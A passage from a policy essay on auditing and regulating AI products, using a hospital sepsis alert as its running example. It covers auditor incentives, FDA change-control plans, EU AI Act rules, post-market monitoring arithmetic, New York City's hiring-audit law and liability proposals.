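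Insurers would be a poor choice of auditor for the sepsis alert. An insurer wants to avoid claims, and most families of patients the alert misses will never know that software was involved. A product could therefore miss twice as many cases as promised and still cost its insurer very little.

An oversight board can increase q by inspecting finished audits. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can bar them from the field. In the example at the start, a lenient auditor had a 5% chance of being exposed and losing $2 million. If a board repeated three in ten audits and always noticed leniency, the expected loss would be at least $600,000, more than the $500,000 in fees.

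*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a board to write and keep revising the methods of AI audits. It argues that fixed standards are harmful because they multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. Its example is ChatGPT, which changed its underlying model and gained the ability to handle images in less than a year. The argument is good for general-purpose models but weaker for the sepsis alert, because researchers will still measure sensitivity the same way in ten years. Even there, a board would be useful for adding checks when someone discovers a new way for tests to go wrong, such as counting alerts that came after doctors had already ordered treatment.

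Auditors have more reason to be careful if patients can sue them for negligently passing a dangerous product, and the EU already requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance. But a small non-profit could not pay large damages, and the fear of lawsuits might drive good auditors out of a field that has too few. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. That seems right, provided the protection does not cover an auditor who never reran the company's test.

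### Evidence from finance and from factories

Limiting the share of an audit firm's revenue that can come from one client is not enough, as the Enron case shows. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. This was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below a limit of 10% or 15%, but Enron mattered a great deal to the partners and the office that handled its account. A limit for AI auditors should therefore apply to the office or team as well as the firm, and auditors should also be banned from selling advice to the companies they audit.

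Research on financial audits supports some smaller remedies. According to Brundage and colleagues, requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results, and publishing the terms of the audit may do so too. The Illinois law already requires the signature, which costs almost nothing and means a bad audit damages a named person's reputation.

The best test of assignment and pooled fees comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly chose a group of factories and randomly assigned auditors to them. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. Auditors in the new system were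 about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of assignment, the pool and the repeated measurements. A smokestack reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about whether a safety framework is adequate. Testing the sepsis alert is closer to taking a smokestack reading, because a second laboratory can run the same frozen version on the same records and should count the same number of missed patients.

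### An auditor for the sepsis alert

A regulator could build a similar system for medical AI. It would keep a list of accredited laboratories with both clinical and machine-learning staff, and choose one at random for each application. The company could object to a laboratory for having a conflict of interest, but not for being strict.

The cost would be modest for the industry as a whole. If a fifth of the 331 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2025 had required a full audit at $150,000 each, the pool would have needed about $10 million that year, plus about $1 million to repeat one audit in ten. The regulator could base each company's contribution on its revenue, so that a twenty-person firm with no sales would pay less than a large manufacturer. That would be impossible if each company had to hire its own auditor at the market price.

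A laboratory that earns a fixed fee and has no client to please is mainly tempted to do too little work. Suppose it could save $60,000 by skipping the review of patient records. If the regulator repeats one audit in ten and a laboratory caught skipping the review loses $2 million in future work, the expected loss is $200,000, which is more than the laboratory would save.

Random assignment works only if there are several laboratories. With only two on the list, each could expect about half of all applications, and the regulator would find it hard to remove either. Until there are more, the regulator would do better to run the most important tests itself and use outside laboratories for the rest.

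## Deciding, attaching conditions and auditing again after changes

After the laboratory tests the sepsis alert, the regulator can allow its sale for the use the company claimed, allow only a narrower use, attach conditions or refuse the sale.

Approval for a narrower use makes sense if the product works for some patients or settings and staff can easily tell which ones. For example, the regulator could limit the alert to wards where nurses take vital signs at least every four hours. Approval with conditions makes sense if only wider use can answer a remaining question and the product would do little harm in the meantime, even if the answer is bad. If the regulator refuses approval, it should say what new evidence would change its decision, because otherwise the company can only guess.

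Approvals often combine several conditions. In 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore only for patients whom a doctor suspects of having sepsis and who have had a blood culture ordered. The labelling must name any groups of patients for whom the software may work less well. The company must also monitor the software's performance in real use, look for the causes of any change, and have a procedure for telling users how well it currently performs. But the FDA's order doesn't specify how far performance may fall before the company has to act, so the company can decide that itself.

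### A draft decision for the sepsis alert

Suppose the laboratory tests the alert on 4,040 ward patients, of whom 283 develop sepsis. A usable report could fit on one page:

| Entry | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.3, frozen on 1 March, with a fixed alert threshold |
| Claim | Flags adults on general wards in the 24 hours before sepsis begins |
| Sensitivity | 256 of 283, or 90.5% (95% interval 86.5–93.4%); the interval had to be above 85% |
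| Specificity | 3,390 of 3,757, or 90.2% (89.2–91.1%); the interval had to be above 88% |
| Correct alerts that came before staff ordered treatment | 148 of 256, or 57.8% (51.7–63.7%); the mark was more than half |
| Sensitivity in patients with kidney disease | 23 of 28, or 82.1% (64.4–92.1%) |
| Not examined | Maternity and intensive care; wards that keep paper records; effect on deaths |
| Disagreement | The company wanted to exclude 10 missed patients whose sepsis began before their first blood results arrived, which would raise sensitivity to 93.8%. The laboratory counted them because nurses would get no warning about them. |
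| Decision | Pass with conditions |

The alert meets all three marks, but the result for patients with kidney disease is uncertain. The alert may work as well for them as for everyone else, or it may miss more than a third of their sepsis cases. Refusing permission would keep a useful product from the other patients, and kidney disease is too common on general wards to exclude everyone who has it.

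The regulator could instead allow the sale on these conditions:

- The screen warns nurses that the alert may miss sepsis in patients with kidney disease, and hospitals keep up their usual checks on them.
- The company pays for an independent review of another 283 sepsis cases in this group, with the same 85% mark.
- If the company misses the mark or hasn't filed the result within a year, it must label the alert as not validated for these patients.

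The deadline is realistic. Ten hospitals that together treat 100,000 ward patients a year would have about 7,000 sepsis cases. If a tenth of those were in people with kidney disease, the company would have its 283 cases in about five months.

### How a result expires

The laboratory's report applies to version 2.3. Device changes generally require a new application to the FDA, such as another 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Even a small physical change can require one. The maker of IntelliSep, a blood test for sepsis, applied after changing the plastic and a filter in its cartridge. To show that results were unaffected, it tested the same patients' samples with the old and new cartridges. The FDA received the application on 27 March 2025 and cleared the new cartridge on 19 November, nearly eight months later.

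The same comparison is much quicker for software. The laboratory could run the old and new versions of the sepsis alert on the same 4,040 records in an afternoon, and doctors could read the records where the two disagree.

An audit result can also become outdated when the software hasn't changed. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, describe draft FDA guidance that warns of changes in patients, disease patterns and the systems that supply a device's inputs. For example, if a hospital buys a laboratory analyser that gives slightly lower readings, the alert may flag fewer patients, and the nurses may not notice.

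*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the FDA's quality rules require new checks after release when a product's design changes, but its performance can drift even when the design stays the same. Changes at the hospital should therefore also end an audit report's validity.

One of those events is the supplier replacing the foundation model behind the chat window that the company added to the alert. The company should treat the replacement as a new version and repeat the original tests before nurses use it. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old model, the company should switch the chat window off until the tests are finished.

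### Approving changes in advance

Waiting eight months for every update would discourage companies from improving their software. In 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA authorise predetermined change control plans, like the one for the insulin app UpDoc, which let a company make the changes they list without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what a plan should contain.

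One of the guidance's examples is an intensive-care alarm whose maker wants to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity. A similar plan for the sepsis alert would work like this:

1. **Describe the change.** The company will retrain the model once a year on new records from adult general wards, using the same measurements. It aims to raise specificity from 90% to 93%, which would cut false alarms from 93 to 65 per 1,000 patients.
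2. **Write the protocol.** This covers how the company will collect data and keep test patients separate, how it will retrain the model, what test the new version must pass, and how it will install and monitor the update. To pass, the new version must have a significantly higher specificity than the original, and a sensitivity no more than 3 points lower.
3. **Assess the impact.** The company explains the benefits and risks of the change. A model that sends fewer alerts might miss more people with kidney disease, for example, so the company must show how its tests would reveal this.
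4. **Get authorisation.** The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the alert itself.
5. **Retrain and test.** If the new version passes, the company can release it, update the labelling and tell hospitals what has changed. If the new version fails, the company records the failure and does not release it.

The plan covers only what it describes. In the FDA's example, the retrained alarm turns out to predict that a patient will become unstable. This is a new claim, so the company has to apply again. A company would probably also have to apply again if it made a planned change but used a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

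The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with the latest one. This stops small losses from building up, as they can along a chain of predicates. If the sepsis alert lost 2 points of sensitivity with each yearly update, the second update would be 4 points below the original and would fail.

A company can still pass by trying repeatedly. If it trains ten inadequate models and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The regulator could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and requiring the company to report the failures.

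Few companies use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers could not identify the reasons. One may be that a company has to know which changes it will want and how to test them before it sells the device.

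### The EU's test for changes

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The American and EU rules would treat most changes to the sepsis alert similarly:

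| Change | United States | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining that follows an approved plan | No new application | Not substantial |
| The same retraining without a plan | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Substantial if it affects compliance, for example with the accuracy requirement |
| Extending the alert to children | New application | Substantial, because the intended purpose changes |
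| New laboratory equipment at a hospital | No new application | Not a change to the system |

The EU test leaves a lot to the developer's judgment, because the Act doesn't specify how far accuracy must fall to affect compliance. The test can also apply to customers, so a hospital that substantially modifies the alert by retraining it takes on the developer's legal duties.

The EU has a partial safeguard against drift because certificates from notified bodies expire. They last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the uses listed in the AI Act. A CV-screening tool that its developer assesses internally has no such certificate, so this safeguard doesn't cover it.

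### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative AI devices if companies monitor them more closely after sale. According to Innolitics, the monitoring under discussion includes repeating the original benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift.

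Lenz notes that existing guidance already allows the FDA to authorise some devices while questions about their effectiveness remain, if later data can answer them. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do so. A pilot called TEMPO now goes further by exempting companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

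The best argument for trading premarket studies for monitoring after sale is that some failures appear only in use. Innolitics calls a premarket study a snapshot of one version and one group of patients, which the developer has to pay for before it earns anything. Monitoring also covers later versions, other hospitals and rare harms. If the cost of a study would bankrupt the developer, patients may never get a product that would have helped them.

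Innolitics's clients would save money under the trade. The consultancy also argues that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, the FDA would be giving up pre-sale evidence in return for monitoring that would mostly happen regardless. The trade makes more sense if the extra monitoring is compulsory and goes well beyond what companies already do.

The main objection is that early errors harm patients, who often don't know that the product is still being tested. A premarket study can also harm people, but its participants usually give consent, and researchers can test the software on stored records or hide its output from staff.

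The current system for reporting problems is also a weak basis for the trade. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks how companies will track misdiagnoses that don't meet the criteria for an adverse event, which implies that the usual reports may miss them. The American Hospital Association wants the reporting system to capture faults specific to AI, such as differences between training data and real patients, according to 24x7. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "looser than they should be". She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience they don't always.

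Withdrawing a product is difficult once hospitals rely on it. Many organisations kept using Epic's original sepsis model for years after the Michigan study. The FDA may also lack the power to enforce the proposed controls after sale, which Lenz thinks may require new legal authority. Congress should settle that before the agency accepts weaker evidence in exchange for those controls.

### What monitoring would have to catch

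In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) proposes concentrating on AI devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. This would save effort on low-risk tools, but "unpredictable" has to include changes in accuracy. The sepsis alert always gives the same score for the same measurements, yet its accuracy can fall when the patients or the laboratory equipment change.

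For the alert, monitoring would have to detect a fall in sensitivity, a rise in false alarms, and worse performance at one hospital or in one group of patients. It should also show whether nurses act on the alerts, because retraining the model won't help if the alert flags the right patients but nurses have muted it. At an FDA advisory meeting, the psychologist Jessica Jackson argued that monitoring should distinguish failures of the product from failures in how people implement it, according to RAPS's *Generative AI*.

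The speed of detection determines how many patients a fault affects. If a product handles c relevant cases a week, a fault adds d to its error rate, and it takes t weeks to find the fault and stop using the product, the number of extra errors is

c × d × t

The regulator should set a limit on this number before the product is sold. The trade is sound only if monitoring can keep a plausible fault below that limit and someone other than the company can order the product switched off.

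There is no standard trigger for action. In 2025 the FDA asked the public what should prompt a closer assessment of a device in use, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*.

### A monitoring rule for the sepsis alert

A simple rule could have each hospital review its sepsis cases in groups of 100 and count how many the alert missed. If it missed 17 or more, the hospital would inform the regulator and return to the previous version, or switch the alert off, until someone has explained the result.

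| True sensitivity | Expected misses per 100 cases | Chance of 17 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 2% |
| 85% | 15 | 33% |
| 80% | 20 | 81% |

A hospital with 10,000 ward patients a year has about 700 sepsis cases, so a batch takes just over seven weeks to fill. If the review takes another three weeks, the hospital would usually detect a fall to 80% about ten weeks after it began. By then the alert would have missed about 13 more patients than it should have. A fall to 85% would take about six months to detect on average. If the alert still worked properly, the hospital would get a false sign of a fall about once every seven years.

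The hospital has to look for the cases the alert missed. It could search its records for ward patients who had a blood culture and antibiotics, then have a doctor confirm which of them had sepsis. At 20 minutes a record, 700 cases would take about 233 hours a year, plus time to review the patients who did not have sepsis. This method would still miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

Counting alerts each week can reveal some faults much more quickly. The hospital should get about 30 alerts a week, and chance alone would produce fewer than 18 in less than one week in 100. If blood results stopped reaching the software and alerts halved, the count would fall below 18 in about three weeks out of four. Counting takes almost no work, though it can't show whether the alerts are correct.

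Pooling results from several hospitals fills each batch of cases faster, but it can hide a problem at one of them, so each hospital should also keep its own count. Pooling doesn't make a wide launch safe. Suppose the company skips the large test before sale, and the alert's true sensitivity is 80% instead of 90%. If 100 such hospitals install it at the same time, they will have 100 sepsis cases within a day. But the review still takes three weeks, and in that time the alert will miss about 410 more patients than the company's claim implies. With only five hospitals, detection takes about four and a half weeks, but the alert misses only about 30 extra patients. A regulator that accepts less evidence before sale should therefore limit the launch to a few hospitals until the first results are in.

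Monitoring makes up for weak testing less well when the system is a public symptom chatbot. Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a week and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000. Clinicians who read 300 random conversations a week would have a 26% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in any given week. On average they would take about four weeks to find the first, and by then about 400 people would have received dangerous advice. The clinicians could improve their chances by concentrating on conversations about chest pain or overdoses, but the company could test those subjects just as easily before releasing the chatbot.

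## Whether audits should be compulsory

In the United States, a regulator can stop a company from selling a sepsis alert until someone has checked it, but nobody has the same power over a CV-screening tool or a general-purpose language model. Since 2017, researchers, officials and legislators have proposed changing this, and a few governments and industries have tried compulsory checks.

### Proposals since 2017

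*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a federal agency whose approval would be required before certain complex and dangerous algorithms could be sold. The agency would sort algorithms by how well people can predict and explain what they do, and leave most of them alone. It could also approve a product for one use only, such as driving cars on highways, and punish companies that marketed it for other uses.

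The difficulty of such a check depends heavily on the product, as Tutt's sample pass marks show. For self-driving cars, the mark is fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. Test driving alone can't establish that before sale. For hiring software, no protected group may be under-represented by more than 20%, again with 95% confidence. If a tool really selects half the applicants from each of two groups, a test with about 315 people per group would have an 80% chance of showing that it meets this mark.

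Congress has never created the agency. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, treats the idea as part of an "onslaught" of AI regulation.

In its 2023 paper *Safe before sale*, the Ada Lovelace Institute applied the FDA model to foundation models. A developer would have to pass a third-party audit before releasing a model, and each application in a high-risk area would need its own approval. If the sepsis company added a chat window, its supplier would need approval for the language model and the company would need approval for the window. The institute wants regulators to have funding comparable to that of aviation or nuclear regulators, partly from compulsory industry fees. Britain's aviation regulator had over 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million.

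Neither Britain nor the United States has adopted the plan. China has the nearest equivalent. Since 2023 it has required many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, although the assessment is largely about banned content.

NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) recommended compulsory independent evaluations where the risk warrants them. Among the groups that commented, BSA, a software trade association, preferred compulsory internal assessments, and OpenAI argued that voluntary commitments should be enough for matters such as testing before release. The recommendation was non-binding advice to the Biden administration. According to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, including its testing and reporting requirements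 for developers.

Senators Ed Markey and Mazie Hirono introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, health care, credit and criminal justice, among others. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, counts at least six kinds of compulsory assessment in it:

- The developer and each deployer must first consider whether the system could plausibly cause harm.
- If so, they must hire an independent auditor before deployment.
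- Deployers must look for actual harm every year, and hire an auditor again if they find any.
- Developers must review all their customers' assessments annually.

The bill would suit the CV-screening tool better than the sepsis alert, because it mainly defines harm as an adverse effect linked to a protected characteristic, such as race, or an infringement of constitutional rights. An alert that missed 30% of sepsis cases in every group might therefore need no audit. If the alert seemed likely to work worse for one ethnic group, the developer and 100 customers could need 101 audits between them. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Its supporters reintroduced it in late 2025, but it has not become law.

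Other proposals deal only with frontier models. NTIA records that GovAI, a research organisation, asked for compulsory third-party audits before and after release. Advocates of a stricter version also want an outside body to set the safety standard and block any model that fails it, starting with the ten or twelve largest developers. No American law does this, and the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check whether each developer complies with its own framework.

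The most recent proposals are about medicine. In an opinion piece in *JAMA Health Forum*, Scott Gottlieb proposed separate rules for AI built in academic medical centres, according to RAPS. Bergman, one of the researchers who proposed licensing medical AI like clinicians, wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, according to Penn LDI. The office, funded by developers' fees, would use a performance standard to certify AI that works without a clinician. Both plans need legislation that Congress has not passed.

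### The voluntary review of frontier models

The Trump administration chose a voluntary review instead. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order the president signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also help choose those partners, which are meant to use the early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

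Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had a 90-day period. The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. Developers still have some reasons to take part, such as credibility with government agencies and a chance to influence who gets early access, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

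The White House completed the framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. By then a non-profit had sued for information about the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

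Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But those risks don't explain why the public can't see the general rules or a list of participants. The review also covers only one kind of danger, so a model could do well on it and still give unsafe medical advice, such as telling a patient with chest pain to go to bed.

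Political independence is also a concern. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, were asked to report informally to a White House office. Tutt wanted his agency to be politically independent, and a regulator that can block products would need that independence even more than a testing centre does.

### New York City's hiring audits

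New York City has tried compulsory audits outside medicine. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most successful group. Suppose the CV-screening tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women:

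impact ratio for women = 30% / 50% = 0.6

American federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the tool's ratio of 0.6 and keep using it, although applicants could still sue under discrimination law.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool finds good employees. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law does not require any check for age or disability.

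Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test, and an employer with a bad ratio has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't.

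The city did little to check those decisions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement by the city's consumer protection department. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department.

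Local Law 144 is therefore a poor test of whether compulsory audits work. It does show that a legal duty achieves little if companies can exempt themselves, no audit result counts as a failure and nobody looks for offenders. The kind of public register that would help with exempt medical software would also deal with companies exempting themselves here.

### Cars

Europe and the United States have long had different rules for selling cars. In the EU, a national authority must approve each new type of vehicle before sale, after tests on samples. The manufacturer must also show that later cars match the approved type. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its cars meet federal safety standards. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, then buys some cars to test and can order recalls.

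The difference matters more for automated driving, which is harder to test than a seat belt. EU rules from 2022 require the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle to document its safety case and submit to an audit of how it manages safety. The authorities also test the vehicle on tracks and roads. These rules originally covered only up to 1,500 cars of each type per year. US federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but have not included a test of how well software drives. Since 2021 NHTSA has instead required companies to report certain crashes.

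Some American states run their own checks before AI systems are released. In August 2023 California regulators allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to sell driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October one of its cars hit a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the crash. The permit process had not revealed the fault, but it let the state quickly take the cars off the road.

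It's hard to tell which system is safer overall. Americans die on the roads at a higher rate than most Europeans, but they also drive more and have different roads and speed limits. Waymo deployed its driving software without federal approval, and its cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A long approval process could have delayed that benefit, though other companies might not have been as careful as Waymo without one.

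### Banks

Banks check their models internally. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models banks use to make loans, value assets and measure risk. It called for validation by people who had not built the model and would not use it, normally before the bank began using it. The validators were to examine the model's design, compare its predictions with what happened, and have enough authority to get it changed. They could be employees of the same bank, and government examiners would then review how well the bank had validated its models.

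The approach suits banks because a bad model usually costs the bank money, but it can still fail under pressure. In January 2012 JPMorgan's validation team approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio, and the bank's measured risk fell by about half. The traders went on to lose about $6 billion. The bank's own investigation later found that the model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, one of which divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average.

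The bank bore the loss from that mistake itself, but if the sepsis alert misses a patient, the patient suffers and the developer may never hear about it. Similarly, when a credit model wrongly rejects someone, the applicant is harmed and the bank loses only a little interest. In-house validation therefore protects the company from its models better than it protects anyone else.

### Why companies don't test voluntarily

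Companies rarely collect much more evidence than they have to. Only three of the 1,357 AI devices in one search had a registered trial that mainly measured a benefit to patients. Most of these devices had already passed a compulsory check, so the figure also suggests that compulsory checks won't produce good evidence unless the regulator asks for it.

Competition makes voluntary testing harder. Suppose two companies share a market for sepsis alerts worth $10 million. A thorough test costs $1 million and delays the launch, so a company that tests alone makes only $3 million in sales while its rival makes $7 million. If both test, hospitals trust the products more and the market grows to $14 million. After paying for the test, a company earns:

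| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | $6 million | $2 million |
| Company skips the test | $7 million | $5 million |

Each company earns more by skipping the test, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both tested than if neither did. A law that requires testing can therefore benefit the companies as well as the patients, which may be why some developers ask for regulation.

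The table assumes that hospitals can't tell a tested product from an untested one. If they could, a company that tested its product might win more customers, and publishing results in a standard form might be enough without making audits compulsory. This is more plausible when the buyer is a hospital group with its own data scientists than when it is a member of the public choosing a symptom chatbot.

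### What delay costs

Audits delay the benefits of useful products. Suppose that a hospital group has 100,000 ward patients a year and that the sepsis alert would prevent one in ten sepsis deaths, or 140 deaths a year. During a six-month audit, 70 patients would then die whom the alert would have saved.

A bad product can also kill. Suppose a different alert distracts nurses and causes 70 extra deaths a year until someone notices. If p is the chance that a new product is good, an audit saves lives on average when

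(1 − p) × d × H × T > p × B × t

Here d is the share of bad products that the audit catches, H is the number of deaths a bad product causes each year, and T is how long it would stay in use. B is the number of deaths a good product prevents each year, and t is the length of the audit in years. With H = 70, B = 140 and t = 0.5:

| Share of bad products caught | Time a bad product stays in use | The audit saves lives if the chance of a good product is below |
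|---|---|---|
| All | 3 years | 75% |
| Half | 3 years | 60% |
| All | 6 months | 33% |

About three years passed between the release of Epic's first sepsis model and the Michigan study that exposed its weaknesses. The case for an audit is strong if monitoring is slow, and weaker if hospitals can spot a bad product within months. It also depends on the audit catching most bad products, which a check of old records may not do.

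These numbers are invented, and a real product may neither prevent nor cause many deaths. The calculation also leaves out good products that the audit wrongly rejects, and assumes the company could not run the audit alongside its other work. A shorter audit would help in every case. If it took three months instead of six, the first figure in the table would rise from 75% to 86%.

### Small firms and lost products

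The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told NTIA that an audit could cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another group replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing the system. Both can be right, because that cost is trivial for a frontier developer but a serious obstacle for a company of twenty people.

Much of the expense may come from the company's own preparations. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that checking one high-risk system would cost €3,000 to €7,500, but that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. At that price, the check can't include much testing. A developer of medical devices normally needs a quality management system anyway, so compulsory audits would add less to its costs than to those of a recruitment start-up.

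The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) notes that manufacturers have dropped promising tools, citing the cost and complexity of FDA authorisation. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's approach is raising barriers to entry and concentrating the market. It is hard to count the products that never appeared, or to find out how many would have worked. A company that abandons a failing product also has a reason to blame the regulator.

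Other companies redesign their products to avoid FDA review. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* describes developers who remove time-sensitive alerts or avoid showing a specific probability. The foundation generally opposes regulation, but its complaint is fair, because a vague warning is less useful to a nurse than a clear one and making it vague does not make the model more accurate. The problem arises because products get either a full review or none. A short, cheap review for products that only just fall under the FDA's rules would give developers less reason to make them worse.

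NTIA collected other ways to save money without changing what a system must do to pass. A shared body could write standards once for everyone, auditors could run specific queries on the data instead of getting all of it, and the government could help small firms comply. The Ada Lovelace Institute also suggests less restrictive requirements for small companies with few users. That makes sense if the company can sell only to a few hospitals at first, but patients in those hospitals need the same protection as anyone else.

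### Unready standards and false assurance

Several industry groups told NTIA that compulsory audits were premature. The Human Resources Policy Association, for example, argued that no mature standards existed for judging whether AI was biased in hiring. The EU decided to delay its high-risk rules because technical standards were late, which supports the general point.

The objection is weak for some products. A regulator could already require a test of a sepsis alert's sensitivity, for example. Hiring software has a workable measure of unequal selection, but no agreed test of whether the people it rejects would have done the job well. Frontier models have no agreed test for loss of control, so a strict pass mark could block every model or mean very little. A government could start by requiring audits of sepsis alerts, without waiting for agreed tests for hiring software and frontier models.

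A compulsory audit can also become a formality, and buyers may stop asking questions once they see a certificate. About 11 million Volkswagen diesel cars worldwide had software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. The cars had passed the official tests in Europe and the United States before independent researchers measured their exhaust on the road.

Manufacturers' cheating on emissions tests is a good argument against relying on a predictable test, but not against testing at all, since without a test they would have had no need to cheat. The EU responded by adding emissions tests on real roads and giving the European Commission power to check cars already on sale. For AI, secret test questions and repeat audits would serve the same purpose, and publishing a list of what each audit left out would discourage hospitals from reading too much into a pass.

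Industry may also gain too much influence over the regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that regulators depend on companies for expertise when a technology is new, and recommends developing independent expertise in academia and government. It also notes that patient representatives have a say in the FDA's process. Large companies may welcome rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

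Tutt also discusses the common criticisms that federal agencies pursue a narrow mission without regard to side effects, concentrate on whatever is in the news, and treat similar risks differently. He replies that a well-designed agency can avoid these faults just as well as state governments can. That is an argument for a federal agency over state regulation, but it doesn't show that either would do better than no new regulator.

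### Liability

A government could make it easier for injured people to sue instead of requiring an audit. Companies would then choose their own tests, and careful ones would pay less in damages. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes two American proposals. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design, failure to warn and broken warranties. A discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm. A hospital that substantially modified a system could count as a developer.

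Tutt doubts that courts can manage alone, because it will be hard to say what counts as negligence by an algorithm, to trace a harm to its cause, and to divide the blame among the companies involved. Tracing is a particular problem for the sepsis alert. If the company promises a sensitivity of 90% but the true figure is 80%, the alert will miss 14 of every 70 patients with sepsis instead of 7. A product as good as promised would have had a 50% chance of catching any one of those 14 cases. American civil courts usually require a claimant to show a probability above 50% that the defect caused the harm. The alert could therefore miss twice as many patients as the company promised, and no family could win on the statistics alone.

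Logs might sometimes provide better evidence, for example by showing that a blood result never reached the software. A hospital would also have an easier claim than a family, because it could sue over the broken promise without proving which patients were harmed. But someone would first have to measure the software's true sensitivity.

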